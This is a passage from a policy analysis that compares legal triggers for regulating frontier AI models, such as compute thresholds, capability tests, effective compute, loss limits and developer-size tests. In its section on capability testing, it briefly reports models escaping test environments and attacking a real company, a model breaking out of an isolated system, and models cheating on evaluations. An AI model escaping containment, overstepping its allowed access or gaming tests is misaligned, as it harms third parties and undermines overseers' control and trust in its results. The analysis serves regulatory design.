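Kumar and Manning's median forecast is 14–16 models a year within a factor of ten of the largest training run. If the largest run is 3 × 10^26 FLOP in the first year, it is about 1.5 powers of ten above the EU threshold, and fourfold annual growth would widen that gap by 0.6 powers of ten a year. Assuming about 15 new models a year for each power of ten in the gap, about 22 would cross the threshold in the first year, 32 in the second and 41 in the third.

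The number of models with duties under the AI Act could be higher than Kumar and Manning forecast, because they used a database of notable models that leaves out many smaller ones. It could also be lower, because the Act doesn't apply to models offered only outside the EU and may not cover image and video generators. A year after their forecast, Bertuzzi reported that tens of models were likely to cross the threshold within months. The Commission had still not committed to changing the threshold, and the July 2026 amendments left it unchanged.

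Whether the law is over-inclusive in covering these extra models depends on its purpose. By the Act's relative standard, a model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 2028 will probably not belong in the class. But it may be more dangerous in absolute terms than anything legislators had seen when they chose the threshold, and the existence of better models would not make a biological weapon less deadly. If algorithmic efficiency grows 1.9-fold a year, 10^25 FLOP in 2028 will achieve as much as about 2.5 × 10^26 would have in 2023. At threefold a year, the equivalent is 2.4 × 10^27.

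Raising the threshold to 10^26 would roughly halve the median forecast for the end of 2028, from 165 models to 81. It would also remove the presumption from models like the many 2026 Claude releases trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, some of which advanced the frontier. The Commission could still designate such models individually, but it would first have to notice them. For a regulator worried about missing dangerous models, this is a strong reason to keep the threshold at 10^25 and lighten the duties on providers whose models are clearly behind the frontier.

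### Anthropic's lower threshold and Sacks's objection

American bills often use a high training threshold. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists the size of covered models among the points on which existing frameworks differ. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that when SB 53 passed, outside analysts estimated that only a few models exceeded its threshold. Anthropic now proposes covering large developers' models starting at 10^25 FLOP, the same figure the EU uses.

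David Sacks objected to a threshold at 10^25 on 30 November 2026, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, appealed for federal legislation. According to EconoTimes, Sacks argued that the threshold would impose costs on small firms and independent developers whose systems are less capable than the leading ones. Rich companies can absorb such costs more easily, so the rule could protect them from competition. Sacks had argued before that smaller, focused models put pressure on the big providers by being cheaper and faster.

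Cost estimates support this objection to a threshold that applies to everyone. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, the compute for a 10^25 FLOP training run cost about $7 million. A $2 million examination would add almost 30% to that cost, but less than 3% to the cost of a run ten times as large.

This objection has much less force against a rule that covers only large developers. Lowering the compute threshold would mainly bring in more models from companies that already have the heavier duties, including Anthropic. California added its revenue test for the same reason Sacks gives. An analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes the test as a way to spare smaller start-ups. The legislature later raised it from $100 million to $500 million to meet opponents' concerns, according to another analysis by the committee.

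SB 53's test counts a company's gross revenue from any business, so a bank or a car maker with $500 million in revenue would count as large. Few such firms will train a model with 10^26 FLOP, but many could afford a $7 million training run. Lowering the compute threshold while keeping this revenue test could therefore bring in companies with large sales but almost no staff who understand AI safety. A test based on revenue from AI, or on spending on AI research, would fit better.

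### Comparing the other triggers

Several of these proposals replace compute or supplement it. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* gives one reason for seeking alternatives. When legislators drafted the AI Act, pre-training accounted for 90–99% of a model's training compute and was a reasonable proxy for its capabilities. Developers now also rely on distillation, synthetic data and reasoning training. Caputo's *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) had already warned that governments were writing laws on the assumption that more advanced AI would come from larger pre-training runs, just as companies were turning to other methods.

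The table shows which kinds of surprise each trigger can deal with. A trigger counts as catching a capability if it leads to an examination of the model that has it, whether or not the examiners find the capability.

| Trigger | Jump along compute | Jump off compute | Unforecast capability | Known before training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed compute threshold | Yes, above the threshold | No | Yes, above the threshold | Yes |
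| Capability threshold | Yes, if someone tests for it | Yes, if someone tests for it | Only if a broader test selects the model | No |
| Effective compute | Yes, above the threshold | Partly, depending on how efficiency is measured | Yes, above the threshold | Roughly |
| Percentile of compute, or distance from the largest run | In the largest models | No | In the largest models | Only if it uses past models |
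| Risk index | Usually | Partly | Partly | Only in part |
| Developer's revenue or spending | In large companies | In large companies | In large companies | Yes |
| Pretraining loss | Yes, below the set loss | Only if it comes from better pretraining | Yes, below the set loss | Roughly |
| Serious incident | After it shows itself | After it shows itself | After it shows itself | No |

### Testing for the danger itself

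Capability thresholds are closer than the other triggers to what a law about catastrophic risk is meant to prevent. Developers already use them in their safety frameworks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes how developers first specify an ability that would be intolerable without enough safeguards, such as helping people with basic technical training to create and use a biological weapon. They can then ask novices to carry out a harmless simulation of the main steps, some with the model and some without, and measure how much the model raises the success rate.

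Such a test can be inconclusive even when everyone agrees on what to measure. Suppose 10% of 40 novices succeed without the model and 25% of another 40 succeed with it. The model appears to add 15 percentage points, but the 95% margin of error is about 16 points. If the law put the threshold at 20 points, this experiment couldn't show whether the model exceeded it.

A capability test also reveals nothing about what a model will learn if it is run before training, when the model's parameters are still random numbers. Developers can test partly trained versions during a run, or forecast some scores from smaller models, but those forecasts are of limited use for abilities that no model has yet. A company therefore can't use a capability threshold to determine, before training starts, whether it needs better security against theft.

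The incident at Hugging Face shows why a duty to use a secure test environment has to begin before the test, so the test's result can't be what triggers it. One of the two models was unreleased, and the harm happened during the test, for which OpenAI had switched off safety filters to measure the models' full hacking ability.

The same incident shows how a test can miss what its designers weren't looking for. OpenAI was testing how well the models could carry out particular cyberattacks in a controlled setting, not whether they would leave that setting and attack a real company to get the answers. People had nonetheless foreseen the general danger. OpenAI's first security hire told KQED that models breaking through infrastructure to reach a goal had been a focus of the work there, and in April an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model had escaped from an isolated system when a researcher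 challenged it to.

Models can also distort a score by cheating. A few months before the incident, METR found that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks, as Arnold and Llerena note. If a model finds the answers instead of solving the problems, a high score may measure the wrong skill.

Broad tests reduce the need to name every danger in advance. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for companies whose models are behind the frontier, begins with cheap tests and a threshold for general capability, then adds thresholds for hazardous abilities. Abilities tend to improve together, so a high general score is a reason to search for dangers that nobody has listed. *Frontier AI Auditing* also uses general performance, defining frontier AI as systems no more than a year behind the state of the art. Broad tests would have identified the strong Claude models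 that a 10^26 threshold misses, but only after training. A model with one dangerous specialty could also get a low general score.

### Effective compute and pretraining loss

Effective compute is meant to keep the advance notice that training compute gives while correcting for better methods. One way to calculate it is to estimate the compute an older method would have needed to reach the same pretraining loss. In the invented example used earlier for scaling laws, the old method reaches a loss of 2.05 with 10^25 FLOP and 1.95 with 10^26. If a new method reaches 1.95 with 10^25 FLOP, its algorithmic efficiency is 10 and the model's effective compute is 10^26.

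Effective compute based on loss would capture a jump that comes from better data or a better training recipe. It would also capture much of what a small model gains from distillation, because the model predicts text better than its own training compute would suggest. But it leaves out improvements from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's o3 scored 22 points above GPT-4o at almost the same loss, so this method would give the two models nearly the same efficiency.

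A regulator could instead base efficiency on benchmark scores, which do reflect reinforcement learning, but the calculation would then have to wait for a finished model. A developer could estimate effective compute in advance by assuming that its next model will be as efficient as its last. If the last model had an efficiency of 5, a planned run of 4 × 10^25 FLOP would have an effective compute of 2 × 10^26 FLOP. The estimate would be too low whenever the developer had just found a better method, which is when the correction matters most.

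Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI has proposed limits on pretraining loss. Loss falls when a developer uses more compute or finds better data or algorithms, so a limit on it could keep up with many kinds of technical progress. Such a limit could also give advance notice, because some abilities have appeared at about the same loss in models of different sizes, and scaling laws let a developer predict loss quite well before a run.

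Jared Kaplan of Anthropic objects that reinforcement learning doesn't change a model's pretraining loss, so it could make the model much more dangerous without bringing it closer to the limit. The losses Kaplan published raise two further difficulties. Losses from different companies aren't comparable, so a single legal limit would need a common test. Even within Anthropic, a lower loss didn't always mean a more capable model.

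A regulator could solve the comparison problem by testing models on a secret collection of text, using a measure that doesn't depend on how a model splits text into tokens. The regulator would have to keep the text out of every company's training data, because a model that had already seen it would predict it unusually well. This approach wouldn't solve the problem with reinforcement learning.

### Thresholds that move by themselves

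Hooker recommends a threshold that adjusts automatically to a percentile of the models released each year. If developers release 100 models in a year and the law covers the top 5% by compute, it covers five, however much compute they used. Kumar and Manning examine a similar rule that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run. Under their forecast, the number of covered models stays fairly steady, so a regulator could plan its staffing.

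Neither rule keeps the threshold at a constant level of danger. Suppose the largest run uses 3 × 10^26 FLOP, so that Kumar and Manning's rule covers models above 3 × 10^25. If another company then trains a model with 3 × 10^27 FLOP, the threshold rises tenfold. A new model trained with 10^26 FLOP would now escape the law, although it would be no less dangerous than before the threshold rose. A moving threshold based on compute also fails to account for better methods, as a fixed one does.

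A percentile threshold depends heavily on what counts as a model. The top 5% of 100 models is five, but if the regulator also counts 900 small variants made by hobbyists, the top 5% is 50. Developers would also need to know the threshold before they start training, and nobody knows in January what others will release by December. Using the previous year's models would solve this, but the threshold would always be a year old. To apply the rule based on the largest run, the regulator needs an accurate compute figure for that run, which its developer may keep secret.

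Hooker's second recommendation is a risk index that combines several measures, so that the law doesn't depend on compute alone. An index could include test scores to catch some capable models that were trained with little compute. But if it averages the scores, it can miss a model that is dangerous in one area. Suppose an index averages scores out of 10 for biology, cyberattacks and autonomy, and the law applies above 5.5. A model that scores 6 on all three is covered, but one that scores 10 in biology and 3 on the others averages 5.3 and is not covered, though it may be more dangerous. Using the highest score would avoid this.

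### Triggers based on the developer

A company knows its revenue and spending before it trains a model. A law that covered all of a large company's general-purpose models would apply whether a new ability came from more compute, a better algorithm or distillation. It would also cover the Claude models that fall below 10^26 FLOP. SB 53, by contrast, uses its revenue test only to narrow the group of developers that its compute threshold has already selected.

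Lawmakers also have good reason to regulate the company and not only the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends examining a company's practices as a whole, because risk also comes from its computing hardware, its security and how it uses models internally. For example, the escape from OpenAI's test environment depended on the environment as well as the models.

A company's spending is a better sign of how likely it is to discover new methods than the size of a single training run. Research experiments can use huge amounts of compute without counting toward any model's total, but they do appear in a research budget. The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a proposed ballot initiative, lists six measures of a developer's size, including more than $500 million a year in AI research and development, more than $1 billion in capital raised for AI, and training with more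 than 10^26 FLOP. It has a separate capability requirement. A measure of capital raised would identify well-funded start-ups with no revenue, on which SB 53 imposes only its lighter duties.

Tests based on the cost of a single training run work less well. SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act*, would have covered a model only if training took 10^26 FLOP and cost at least $100 million. At the 2024 price of $70 million for 10^26 FLOP, $100 million bought about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP, so the cost condition was already the stricter one. Kumar and Manning use an estimate that AI chips become 1.65 times as efficient each year. If prices fell at that rate for three years, the same 10^26 FLOP run would cost about $16 million, and $100 million would buy 6.4 × 10^26 FLOP. The compute needed to meet the cost condition would rise while better methods reduced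 the compute needed for any given ability. The bill's yearly inflation adjustment would have raised the threshold further.

All triggers based on a developer's size can miss capable models from small companies, which can adopt a published method or distill a larger model. They also do little to identify which of a large company's many models deserve attention.

### Using several triggers together

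The way a law joins its conditions decides which kind of mistake becomes more common. If a model has to meet two conditions, the law covers fewer harmless models and misses more dangerous ones. If either condition is enough, the reverse happens. An invented example with 200 new models, ten of them dangerous, shows the difference:

| Developer and training compute | Models | Dangerous models |
|---|---|---|
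| Large developer, above 10^26 FLOP | 20 | 6 |
| Large developer, 10^25 to 10^26 | 30 | 2 |
| Large developer, below 10^25 | 50 | 1 |
| Small developer, 10^25 to 10^26 | 20 | 1 |
| Small developer, below 10^25 | 80 | 0 |

With these numbers, the possible rules would give the following results:

| Rule | Models examined | Dangerous models covered |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10^26 FLOP | 20 | 6 |
| Above 10^25 FLOP | 70 | 9 |
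| Above 10^25 FLOP and a large developer | 50 | 8 |
| Any model from a large developer | 100 | 9 |
| Above 10^25 FLOP or a large developer | 120 | 10 |

The rule that resembles Anthropic's proposal covers two more of the dangerous models than the 10^26 FLOP threshold does, and it exempts every small developer. However, it misses the dangerous model from a small developer, which a 10^25 threshold for all developers would cover. A law could reduce the risk of missing such models by requiring small developers above 10^25 FLOP only to notify the government and run a few cheap tests. If a test gave a worrying result, the government could require a full examination and help pay for it, which would answer most of Sacks's objection.

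Such a law could use each trigger at the stage where it works. Before training, a company that expected to cross the low compute threshold would notify the regulator, protect the model against theft and prepare a secure place to test it. During and after training, broad, inexpensive tests would identify the models that need detailed tests for particular dangers, and the results of the detailed tests would determine the safeguards. The company would repeat the tests after important changes, because *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

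The law would still need a way to find dangerous models below 10^25 FLOP, such as the EU's power to designate individual models or a duty to report serious incidents regardless of a model's compute. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describe SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later policy, and treat the choice of which companies to cover as one of its important design decisions. If a law collects no evidence about models below its threshold, legislators are unlikely to learn that the threshold is too high.

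Testing a random sample of the smaller models would provide some of that evidence. If a regulator tested 20 of them and found none dangerous, the true share of dangerous models could still be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence. If it tested 100 and found none, the upper limit would be about 3%. Sampling can therefore show that dangerous abilities have become common below the threshold, but it would probably miss the first small model to acquire one.
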